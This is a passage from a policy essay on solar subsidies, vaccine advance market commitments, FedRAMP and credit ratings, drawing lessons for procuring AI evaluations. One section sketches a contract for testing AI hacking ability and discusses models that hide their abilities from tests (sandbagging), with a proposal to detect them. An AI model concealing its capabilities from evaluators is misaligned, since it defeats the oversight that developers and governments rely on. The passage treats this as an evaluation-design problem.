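Nemet tried to get past the correlation by building an engineering model of panel costs with seven factors and tracing how each changed between 1975 and 2001. Manufacturing experience only weakly explained the changes in the three most important factors, which were the panel's efficiency, the size of the factory and the price of silicon. Silicon, for instance, was mostly a product of the computer chip industry, and solar manufacturers used wafers that chipmakers had rejected.

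*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) extends this approach to 2012. It attributes 8% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with Nemet's later figure of 46%. Much of the gap arises because Nemet assumed that all costs shrank as factories grew, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. Studies of this kind are clear about their arithmetic, but their results depend heavily on such assumptions.

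Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in costs over the whole period from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning from routine production. To estimate how much policies that enlarged the market contributed, they add scale, routine learning and half of the research, reasoning that companies pay for roughly half of research spending and do so because they expect customers. The total is about 60%, or about a third if company research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely.

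The cost of solar panels per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001, and then to $1.08 in 2012. Almost nine-tenths of the fall in dollars came before Germany's subsidy law could have had much effect. In percentage terms, the decline sped up only moderately after 2001, from about 9% a year to about 11%. The source of the savings did change. A typical factory grew from 13 megawatts a year in 2001 to 1,000 in 2012, and factory size accounts for 36% of the fall in cost over that period. It is hard to imagine anyone building factories on that scale without the subsidised demand. Nemet made a similar point to MIT News, crediting policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China with the market's growth.

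*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates what would have happened without subsidies, which dividing up past savings can't show. It models 15 manufacturers competing in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world from 2010 to 2015. In the model, a manufacturer can pay to make its panels more efficient, which lowers its production costs because each watt needs less material. The investment is worth more when the manufacturer expects to sell more panels. Gerarden estimated how strongly buyers responded to prices and subsidies, and inferred each firm's costs from its market share. He then calculated that each improvement must have cost about $109 million for the firms' actual decisions to make sense. Finally, he removed the subsidies and ran the model again.

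Gerarden estimates that without subsidies, people would have installed 51% fewer solar panels, even if production costs had fallen as they did. German subsidies account for about a quarter of that difference. Allowing for manufacturers investing less in a smaller market, Gerarden estimates that installations would have been 78% lower and prices would have fallen only about a third as much as they did.

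The 51% estimate is better supported than the 78%. Gerarden could observe efficiency, but it explains only between 3% and 32% of the fall in costs over those years. To reach 78%, he assumed that subsidies drove all the other savings to the same degree, and he calls the result "somewhat speculative". Innovation raised the estimated benefits of the subsidies by about 4% when he counted only the efficiency gains, and more than doubled them under the broader assumption. Neither total subtracts the cost of the subsidies.

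The subsidies certainly increased panel sales by a lot, and they probably made panels cheaper, though nobody has established by how much. Gerarden's results also suggest that the 60% estimate from Kavlak and colleagues is a little too high, because it attributes all the growth to policy when some of those panels would have sold anyway.

The market eventually outgrew its subsidies, but it took a long time. As late as 2012, German sales fell when the government cut the tariff, even though panels were getting cheaper. Philipps and Warmuth now describe a worldwide shift from subsidy programmes to competitive contracts for electricity. Germany initially paid more than 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power, and they put the typical cost from a large plant at about 4.

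### Cheap panels from Chinese factories

The German law paid the same for solar electricity wherever the panels were made. Chinese firms made about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015, helped by their own government's subsidies to manufacturers. Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, also attribute China's rise partly to industrial policy. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) describes the result as the demise of panel manufacturing outside China, and German producers were among those that failed.

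Most of the benefit of the cheaper panels went abroad too. German subsidies had encouraged manufacturers to innovate, and Gerarden estimated that 86% of the extra panels installed as a result were outside Germany. This was very good for the climate, because a panel in India displaces coal just as well as one in Bavaria. But German electricity customers might reasonably have objected, because they were still paying the surcharge.

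Germany could have protected its manufacturers, but doing so would probably have harmed its solar market. The United States put tariffs on imported panels. Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* that domestic manufacturers gained modestly, while consumers and the environment lost more. Total employment in the American solar industry fell, presumably because higher prices meant less work for installers.

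Some of the gains do stay in the country that subsidises demand. ECN (2004), a Dutch energy research institute, found that the costs of a solar installation other than the panel were lowest in the countries with the largest markets. Installers work locally and can't export their experience. Germany therefore built a market and an installation trade, but lost much of the manufacturing. A government that wants both a market and a national industry needs a separate policy for each, and it should decide in advance whether it would mind foreign suppliers winning most of the business.

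ITIF also complains that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternative technologies. Crystalline silicon now has about 98% of the market, which looks like the kind of lock-in that Arthur described, but as with the typewriter keyboard, its dominance doesn't show that a better technology lost.

### Why the subsidy was hard to waste

Solar panels are close to a uniform product. Gerarden modelled them as interchangeable, and manufacturers all use the same measure of efficiency, which anyone can verify. By 2025, ITRPV found almost no price difference between the main types. Manufacturers therefore had to compete largely on cost, and couldn't win business with panels that only appeared to be as good as their rivals'.

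The German law also paid for output that a meter could measure. If a panel failed after three years, its owner got nothing for the remaining seventeen, so buyers had reason to avoid bad panels and officials didn't have to inspect them. The American tax credit, which covers 30% of the upfront cost of a solar system, gives weaker protection because it pays the same amount for a system that performs poorly as for a good one at the same price. The German law did need outside testers for wind power. A turbine kept its higher rate for a period that depended on its output relative to a reference figure for that model, and the law required accredited institutions to measure the performance behind that figure.

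Finally, solar panels had many buyers. About 30,000 German households were already producing solar electricity when SBZ described the early boom. Each bought a small system at a published rate, without negotiating with the government or the manufacturer. Factories could expand to serve thousands of similar orders, and no single customer could stop growth by dropping out.

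## Pneumococcal vaccines: a promise to buy what did not yet exist

An advance market commitment is made before a product is on sale, whereas Germany's solar law paid for electricity from panels that anyone could already buy. Donors first tried the idea on vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was then killing more than 700,000 children under five each year. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poor countries get the vaccines.

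The promise addressed what economists call a hold-up problem, which *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models. Once a company has built a factory to supply poor countries, aid agencies can press it to sell at little more than the cost of making each dose, because it can't get back what it spent on the factory. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none. If donors commit to a higher price beforehand and the company believes them, it has a reason to build.

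### How the money worked

Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for lower-income countries, ran the scheme. The World Bank held the donors' money and took on a legal duty to pay it, so manufacturers had less reason to worry that a donor would change its mind. An independent committee decided which vaccines met a published specification, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, signed the contracts.

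Each manufacturer promised to have a fixed number of doses available every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it got a share of the $1.5 billion, proportional to its share of the 200 million doses a year that Gavi expected to need. The fund paid this as a top-up on early doses, raising the price to $7 a dose until the manufacturer's share ran out. Gavi paid most of the base price, and the receiving country contributed a little.

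Gavi's *How it works* gives the example of a company that promises 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, and so receives a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The company must offer 500 million doses over ten years. At $3.50 a dose, its share of the fund tops up the price of about the first 107 million, or 21% of the total. If countries order every dose, the company earns $750 million on those early doses and $1,375 million on the other 393 million. That averages $4.25 a dose, including 75 cents from the fund. The average top-up is the same for a company of any size, because each company's share of the fund is proportional to the number of doses it promises.

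The link to promised supply was important for encouraging companies to build larger factories. If the fund had simply paid an extra $3.50 for every dose until it was empty, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly. Kremer and colleagues show that if the fund earned interest in the meantime, such a company would have no extra reason to build a larger factory.

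Gavi guaranteed the price much more firmly than the quantity. Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), UNICEF had to order only 20% of a supplier's annual quantity in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For the company in the example, that comes to 22.5 million doses and $157.5 million, about 7% of its possible revenue. The supplier's obligations were stricter. If it refused an order within its promised quantity, UNICEF could end the contract and reclaim the top-up in proportion to the doses still outstanding.

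Manufacturers seem to have valued firmer orders. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to cut its base price from $3.50 to $3.30 by 2014, after Gavi guaranteed payment for 80% of its contracted doses from 2013 to 2015.

### Suppliers, prices and coverage

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010, for 30 million doses a year each. By 2018 they had promised 165 million a year between them and secured 82% of the fund. UNICEF had held back part of the money to attract newcomers, but none arrived until June 2020, when the Serum Institute of India won a contract for 10 million doses a year. Its base price was $2, when GSK was charging $3.05 and Pfizer as little as $2.90, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. The Serum Institute had also received substantial grants to develop its vaccine, so the commitment alone doesn't explain its entry.

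By 2016, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments*, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines. In 2019 coverage in the countries that Gavi supports reached 49% of children, just above the world average of 48%. Supply didn't always keep up. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) counts shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. (MSF, or Médecins Sans Frontières, is a medical charity that has campaigned for lower vaccine prices.)

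The companies have to keep supplying at the capped price after their top-ups run out, and the contracts last until 2029. But the market still depends on donors, who pay much of the base price through Gavi. At one point the vaccine took more than 40% of Gavi's budget for 13 vaccines, according to MSF's *Gavi should stop awarding special funds*. Countries that lose Gavi's support have to pay for the vaccine themselves, and Stop Pneumonia's *Dear Health Ministers…Secure PCV* (2026) still ranks pneumococcal vaccine programmes among the most expensive items in national vaccine budgets.

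### How much the commitment achieved

Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design the scheme, so they have a stake in its reputation. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide and tracked how quickly the ratio rose. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer babies would have been vaccinated and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

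Joel Tan, a reviewer quoted in *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with others and found that their coverage was even lower than for rotavirus, so the choice of rotavirus had not made the scheme look better. But Tan suspected that the health gains were somewhat overstated, because the burden of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the scheme began.

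A bigger difficulty is that the vaccines differed in more than how donors paid for them. The World Health Organization (WHO) had strongly recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the commitment started, and other programmes were promoting it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* therefore did not attribute the results to the commitment alone, and a later evaluation for Gavi suggested that demand might have been high without it.

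Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual. They estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but not how many of those lives were saved because of the commitment. They argue that the vaccine was such good value, at $83 per year of healthy life, that even a small chance of speeding up its spread would have justified the commitment. That may be right, but the same argument would justify almost any scheme for getting the vaccine to children sooner, including an ordinary bulk order.

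MSF objects that the donors chose a disease for which a vaccine already existed. Pfizer's predecessor Wyeth had sold one in the United States since 2000, and poor countries lacked it mainly because of its price. Improved vaccines from GSK and Wyeth were also already in phase III, the last stage of trials before licensing, according to Gavi's 2008 background document, *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*. Evaluators later found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines, though they credited it with expanding supply. MSF is right about the research, and Kremer and colleagues agree that the main task was to get factories built. The pilot is therefore useful evidence about expanding production of a nearly finished product, but very weak evidence about whether a promise to buy can get somebody to invent one.

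MSF also complains that the designers set the $3.50 ceiling without good information on manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that the designers needed to know the lowest price the companies would accept, which could be well above cost, and that losing the vaccine would have been far worse than overpaying. They compare the ceiling with a price of $2. If donors' next best option was to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, offering $2 would have been a mistake if the companies were more than 1.5% likely to refuse. If the alternative cost $150, donors should have accepted a risk of up to 25%.

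The defence therefore depends heavily on what else the money could have bought, and the vaccine's $83 figure suggests that very cheap options exist in global health. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. The price was probably too high, although nobody in 2009 could have known by how much.

### Writing down what counts as success

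Before anyone could earn the top-up, the buyers had to describe the vaccine they wanted. Their specification, called the target product profile, listed 13 attributes, each required to be "unequivocal and measurable". An eligible vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains found in severe cases in the target region, including types 1, 5 and 14. It had to work in at most three doses in a baby's first year, starting by six weeks of age, and keep for two years in a refrigerator.

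One line of the profile excluded Wyeth's original vaccine, which was already on the market, because it covered type 14 but not types 1 or 5. If the profile had asked only for "an effective pneumococcal vaccine", Wyeth could have collected the top-up for a product that missed two of the most common strains in poor countries.

For effectiveness, the profile required an immune response no worse than that of a licensed vaccine, judged by WHO's criteria. New manufacturers could rely on this comparison because earlier researchers had shown that a licensed vaccine worked, by vaccinating children and counting who fell ill. In a large Californian trial, Wyeth's vaccine had prevented 97% of severe infections by the strains it covered.

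The committee could later relax the profile if no manufacturer was able to meet it in time, but could never make it stricter. A company that spent years building a factory to meet the profile therefore knew that the buyers wouldn't demand more just as it finished.

### The same contract for an AI test

Imagine that several governments put $60 million into a fund for a reliable test of whether an AI model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The fund adds $1 million to the price of each of the first 60 tests. The supplier agrees to charge customers no more than $200,000 a test, both during the top-up and for the rest of a five-year contract. Most of the vaccine contract has an equivalent:

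| Subject of the clause | Vaccine | AI hacking test | Could a buyer write it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $7, then at most $3.50 | $1.2 million, then at most $200,000 | Yes |
| Supply | A fixed number of doses a year for ten years | Up to 40 tests a year for five years, each finished within ten days | Yes |
| Consistency | A national regulator clears each batch | Two teams testing the same model separately agree nine times in ten | Yes |
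| Accuracy | Immune response no worse than a licensed vaccine's | The rating matches what the model could do in a real attack | In part |
| Concealment | No equivalent | The test catches a model that hides its ability | In part |
| Lasting value | Covers 60% of the strains in severe cases | The test still works on models released in year five | No |

The accuracy clause is hard because no existing test has a record like that of Wyeth's vaccine. The buyer could create a partial substitute by building 20 realistic company networks, keeping them secret, and requiring the supplier's ratings to predict which models break in. This would work for hacking because an attack on a practice network either succeeds or fails. It wouldn't work for a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, because nobody could responsibly let amateurs try. Even for hacking, the buyer would have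 to assume that the practice networks resemble real ones.

To check whether a supplier's test can detect hidden abilities, the buyer could train ten models to hide their hacking ability, mix them with ten that lack it, and require the supplier to sort at least 18 of the 20 correctly. That requirement would be easy to write into a contract. But a model that has learned on its own to hide its abilities may do so differently from one that researchers trained to hide them, so a supplier could meet the requirement and still deliver a poor test.

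The biggest difficulty is the pace of change. A rule that the specification can only be loosened makes sense when the disease changes slowly. Pneumococcal strains do shift, and Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) describes the present shift as rapid, but AI models change within months. A buyer of AI tests would want the right to tighten the specification. But if it could do so at any time, suppliers would face the hold-up problem again, because the buyer could change the terms after they had invested.

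As a compromise, the original contract could fix the procedure instead of the content. Every six months, an independent committee would try the test on new models and new practice networks under the contract's rules, and the top-up would continue only if the test passed. The vaccine profile did something similar on a small scale by letting future WHO guidance govern some attributes. But the supplier would then bear the risk that AI progress makes its method useless, and would want a higher price in return. The governments would also need a committee that both sides trusted. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies lobby for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals', and many of the people qualified to judge an AI test work for a possible supplier or for a developer.

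For products that are hard to specify in advance, Kremer and colleagues recommend requiring a small payment from the recipient, as the vaccine scheme did. A health ministry that has no use for a vaccine won't pay even 20 cents a dose for it, so the fund keeps its money. With AI tests, this safeguard could backfire if developers made the payment, because a developer might turn down an accurate test and order a lenient one. The payment would have to come from somebody who loses money when the test is wrong, such as an insurer that covers losses from hacking.

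## Cloud security: a procurement rule that created paid assessors

The US government created a business in security assessments by making an assessment a condition of selling to it. This cost less than the vaccine donors' approach of paying extra to get a product made. The government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services, meaning software and computing power that customers use over the internet. In 2011 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use only cloud services that FedRAMP had authorised. To qualify, a supplier has usually had to hire and pay an outside assessor.

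Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted the same service separately. The programme's motto is "do once, use many times", meaning that a single assessment should serve every agency.

### One supplier's route to approval

Imagine a company with 80 employees that sells scheduling software to hospitals and would like to sell it to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the older process, which many suppliers still follow, it usually needs an agency to sponsor it. Some suppliers in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found agencies that wanted their software but not the work of sponsoring it. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, reviews federal programmes for Congress.)

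Once it has a sponsor, the company writes a plan describing how it meets each security requirement, and hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessor agrees a test plan with the agency, tests the service and writes a report. The company adds a schedule for fixing the problems the assessor found. The agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP's staff check the documents. If they are satisfied, they list the service on a public marketplace, and other agencies can adopt it without ordering a new assessment. Afterwards the company scans for vulnerabilities every month, and an assessor reassesses the service each year.

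In late 2024, final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). Eight suppliers gave GAO cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaging about $1.5 million, but GAO warned that they had counted different things, and four had left out their own labour. One supplier's figure of $367,000 covered only the assessor. A small business put its total at $3 million, including staff, contractors and changes to its systems, so preparing for an assessment may cost far more than the assessment itself.

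If the scheduling company expected to make $400,000 a year from federal customers, it would need almost four years to earn back $1.5 million, not counting annual assessments. The expense would be negligible for a company the size of Microsoft.

Agencies pay too. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored from 2020 to 2022, or more than $10 million in all.

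### Growth without visible prices

GAO found in an earlier review that the 24 largest agencies had 390 authorisations in 2017 and 926 two years later. By April 2023 they had 1,478, covering 300 services. That is about five agencies per service, so agencies were reusing authorisations as FedRAMP had promised.

The number of approved services grew slowly, to just over 350 in 13 years. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that the administration had closed one of the two routes to approval before opening a replacement, stranding suppliers that had already invested in the old one. Approvals then sped up. MeriTalk (2025) reported that FedRAMP completed 114 in the first ten months of the 2025 financial year, compared with 49 in all of the previous year. By July 2026 there were about 660 certified services.

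Growth in the number of assessors is harder to judge, because a firm can hold FedRAMP's recognition without assessing anybody. Some firms told FedRAMP (2026) that they had paid for accreditation only to sell advice. Under new rules, a firm that doesn't complete two assessments every two years will lose its recognition. Business among the active firms looks concentrated. Schellman was the first to assess 200 services, according to SamSearch's *Schellman Achieves Milestone with 200 FedRAMP Cloud Service Assessments*. That equals about 30% of the services certified in July 2026, but the comparison is rough because services leave the programme and suppliers change assessors.

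The government doesn't know what assessors charge. The law requires FedRAMP to review assessment costs regularly, but *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* acknowledges that FedRAMP has "no insight" into private contracts. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that suppliers report what they paid. Commenters objected that this was proprietary information, and some warned that companies might falsify it. FedRAMP dropped the proposal five weeks after making it, according to its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). It also dropped a plan to list prices on its marketplace, which nearly all the agencies that commented had supported and nearly all the companies had opposed.

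The case for subsidising a young market often relies on costs falling as the market grows. After 15 years of FedRAMP, officials can't say whether the price of an assessment has fallen.

### Microsoft and its assessors

According to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*, suppliers must hire their own assessors because this saves taxpayers money. But it also lets suppliers choose who examines them. If a supplier expects federal sales of $10 million a year, an assessor whose findings delay approval by six months costs it $5 million in sales, many times the assessor's fee. The supplier therefore has a reason to prefer a less demanding assessor, even if it doesn't care about the fee.

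Two suppliers told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said that a strict interpretation could greatly increase its costs. GAO didn't establish that suppliers shop for lenient assessors, but one would expect them to under these conditions.

A 2026 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica shows how badly the arrangement can go wrong. Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess GCC High, a version of its office software for sensitive government data, and later replaced Coalfire with Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment.

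FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they didn't want their clients to see. This helped its reviewers find problems, but it also amounted to admitting that official reports might omit assessors' real opinions. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

FedRAMP's reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High over three years, largely trying to find out where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. They gave up in October 2023. A new team started again in 2024, reviewed two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence" in its overall security. FedRAMP authorised the product that December, mainly because several agencies were already using it, and attached conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

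The Justice Department had deployed GCC High in 2020, as the rules allowed, and other agencies had followed. Each new user made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse the product. This was a kind of increasing returns, but it strengthened the product's position instead of the test. Adoption also changed the customer's interests. At a meeting in December 2023, Justice's chief information officer sat beside Microsoft's representative and criticised FedRAMP's work. A government that lets agencies use an AI system during its audit should expect similar pressure to approve it.

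GCC High may be an extreme case. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the kind of detail that Microsoft didn't, so a supplier that pays its assessor can still go through a proper examination.

### What accreditation repairs

FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it recognises, so an established assessor could lose business if FedRAMP catches it doing careless work. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan that could have ended with Kratos losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. In 2023 FedRAMP also introduced compulsory training for assessors and planned to check whether firms were using qualified staff.

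Accreditation doesn't guarantee that an assessor knows FedRAMP's rules. FedRAMP says that neither accreditation nor its own recognition process tests for this, and two suppliers told GAO that their assessors didn't always understand the process. Accreditation also doesn't stop suppliers from misleading their assessors. US prosecutors have charged a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture with hiding a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter itself.

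Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued against further scrutiny on the grounds that FedRAMP had approved Kratos and so should accept its answers or take the matter up with Kratos. He had a point, because accrediting assessors saves little work if officials then repeat everything they do. But FedRAMP accredits firms, and the same firm can be rigorous with one client and lenient with another. The invented audit market described earlier recovered once an accreditation body marked the rigorous audits. That remedy requires enough staff to check at least a sample of individual audits.

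FedRAMP found that almost no supplier tried to exceed its minimum requirements. If the rules required something every 30 days, suppliers did it every 30 days for the government, even when they might do it daily for commercial customers. A supplier gains nothing from a better result when every authorised service gets the same listing. FedRAMP has since decided to remove most of these fixed values.

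### The redesign

In March 2025 the government announced FedRAMP 20x, a new process that replaces much of the written description with automated checks. Previously, a company might have written a paragraph explaining that all its staff log in with a second security code. Under 20x, its software could check every account each day and publish a machine-readable count of how many don't use one. The new process also no longer requires an agency sponsor, because FedRAMP carries out the official assessment itself.

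FedRAMP needs the automation. It has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica.

Automated checks still need human review, since a program that reads the wrong setting will keep reporting a pass. In a pilot that ended in March 2026, FedRAMP could review applications faster when assessors had examined the code behind the checks (FedRAMP, 2026). The assessors liked working this way but weren't sure how deeply to test.

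Under the new process described in FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors check that each security practice works and explain their findings and concerns to FedRAMP. They no longer write a separate report or recommend whether FedRAMP should certify a service. They also may not enforce unwritten requirements, or "ghost rules".

Removing the overall recommendation is an improvement, because a favourable verdict was the most valuable thing an assessor could offer a client. But the supplier still chooses and pays the assessor, and keeps the assessor's findings in its own records. Suppliers and assessors may also be getting closer. *FedRAMP 20x*, by the assessment firm A-LIGN, urges suppliers to bring in their assessor at the beginning, so that it can help them confirm that their approach will hold up. FedRAMP allows assessors to give general advice but forbids them from telling a supplier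 that a particular design will pass, a distinction that will be hard to enforce.

Assessors' legal position has also weakened. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, FedRAMP is now expected by law to do the assessing and is allowed, but not required, to use independent assessors. For now, assessors still have plenty of potential work. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that nearly 100 products had entered the new process by November 2026, including some from Anthropic. The AI search company Perplexity had just become the first to get a full certificate at the level most cloud services need, and OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot version. AI companies are thus already buying assessments because of a government purchasing rule, although these assessments cover the security of the service and not what the model might do.

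FedRAMP has become faster, but it is harder to tell whether it has become better. By July 2025, it was typically completing its review of an agency's authorisation in under five weeks (FedRAMP, 2025). People who have worked there told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. The agency that houses it replied that FedRAMP's role is to give other agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to make that judgement.

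Monitoring after approval has been weak as well. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) sent a test message to every certified supplier, and the suppliers of ten services never replied, even after FedRAMP asked their customers for help. It also said that the monthly scans most older services rely on are insufficient. Stricter rules take effect on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March.

### Who would buy an assessment without the rule

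Suppliers' fees fund FedRAMP's assessors, and the public contribution is small compared with a federal cloud market worth billions of dollars. In that sense the market sustains itself. But it depends on agencies following the purchasing rule, because each exception weakens a supplier's reason to pay for an assessment. In 2019, 15 of the 24 largest agencies admitted to using unauthorised services, and one of them used 90. Nine agencies were still doing so in late 2022, which GAO attributed partly to poor monitoring by the budget office.

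Some buyers outside the federal government have come to rely on the same assessments. The Pentagon requires its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards, so companies such as Boeing bought GCC High. This demand still comes indirectly from federal purchasing. GovRAMP, a separate public-sector programme, is looking at ways to align its process with FedRAMP 20x.

There is less reason to think that private customers depend on FedRAMP. A marketplace listing is good advertising, but suppliers often run a separate version of their service for the government, and four told GAO that they had to duplicate security functions to do so. A hospital that buys the commercial version learns little from an assessment of the federal one. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to let suppliers use outside security frameworks, such as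 the SOC 2 reports that business customers already request. If the purchasing rule disappeared, most suppliers would probably keep those reports and stop paying for FedRAMP assessments.

The same limit could apply if governments made audits a condition of buying AI, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Google already sells agencies a separate product, Gemini for Government. Auditors of that product might learn little about the version everyone else uses unless the contract also required them to examine the underlying model and the company that built it.

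## Credit ratings: official recognition, concentration and lenient grades

FedRAMP's staff could still refuse a product after reading an assessor's report. US financial regulators gave private assessors more power by writing credit ratings into their rules for decades, so a rating company's opinion of a bond determined who could legally own it. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Grades of BBB− and above are called investment grade, and anything lower is called junk.

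### How an opinion acquired legal force

In 1936 a federal regulator banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, decided to use ratings in setting how much capital securities brokers must hold. It had to specify whose ratings counted, because otherwise a broker could have bought a AAA rating from any firm willing to sell one. It therefore created a category called "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and immediately admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Regulators of banks, insurers and money market funds later adopted the same category.

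The economist Lawrence White told the Senate that this category became a barrier to entry. An agency needed customers to become nationally recognised, but it needed that recognition to attract them. By the end of 2000, several mergers had left only the original three with the status. The SEC had proposed a formal definition in 1997 but still hadn't adopted one in 2003, when it recognised a Canadian agency by letter. That year White told the House Financial Services Committee that the barriers were "nearly impervious".

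The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, which is a difficult business because subscribers can share the ratings with others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate, in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Investors then got the published ratings free. An AI evaluator that tried to sell its reports to a developer's customers would face the same problem of buyers sharing them.

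In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount they borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A company borrowing $500 million would pay up to $212,500 but save $1.25 million a year if a better grade lowered its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

### How mortgage securities got their grades

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage securities and sold them in slices. The bottom slice absorbed the first losses, which protected the slices above it. A rating agency decided how large this cushion had to be for the top slice to be rated AAA.

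Suppose a bank has $1 billion of mortgages. One rating agency requires a cushion of 20%, leaving $800 million of AAA bonds to sell, and another requires 15%, leaving $850 million. If investors pay three cents more per dollar for AAA bonds, the second agency's leniency is worth $1.5 million to the bank. The bank can ask both agencies for a preliminary view and hire the second, a practice known as ratings shopping. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a passage saying that competition in parts of the market "actually penalizes quality", because the work goes to whichever agency accepts the smallest cushion for its highest grade.

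Shopping for ratings was easier with mortgage securities than with ordinary company bonds. Moody's and S&P use companies' public accounts to rate nearly all US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. But a bank selling mortgage securities could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information the agency needed.

The lower slices were hard to sell, so banks bundled them into new securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced those in turn. Agencies rated much of the result AAA. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

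An agency that turned down a doubtful deal lost the fee, and the fees were growing quickly. Senator Carl Levin, who led an inquiry for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

Regulation gave investors a reason to want a high grade even if they thought it was lenient. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can't buy a bond rated below that level, whatever its managers think of the borrower. An insurer needs less capital for a highly rated bond. This kind of legal support can sustain a market for lenient audits.

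Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that the two agencies later cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The subcommittee also blamed the suddenness of the downgrades. Because the rules tied ownership to ratings, the late corrections forced some investors to sell bonds they could no longer hold.

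### Was it an honest mistake?

Moody's told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 it believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection (Weill 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). Forecasting was hard because many of the riskier kinds of loan were new, and there was little data on how they performed when house prices fell. Many investors with their own money at stake made the same mistake.

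But the Senate investigators also released internal documents showing that both agencies had failed to heed their own staff's warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011). The shortage of data doesn't explain why the agencies gave borrowers the benefit of the doubt, because a cautious agency could have demanded a larger cushion against losses. However, it would have lost the deal to a less cautious one.

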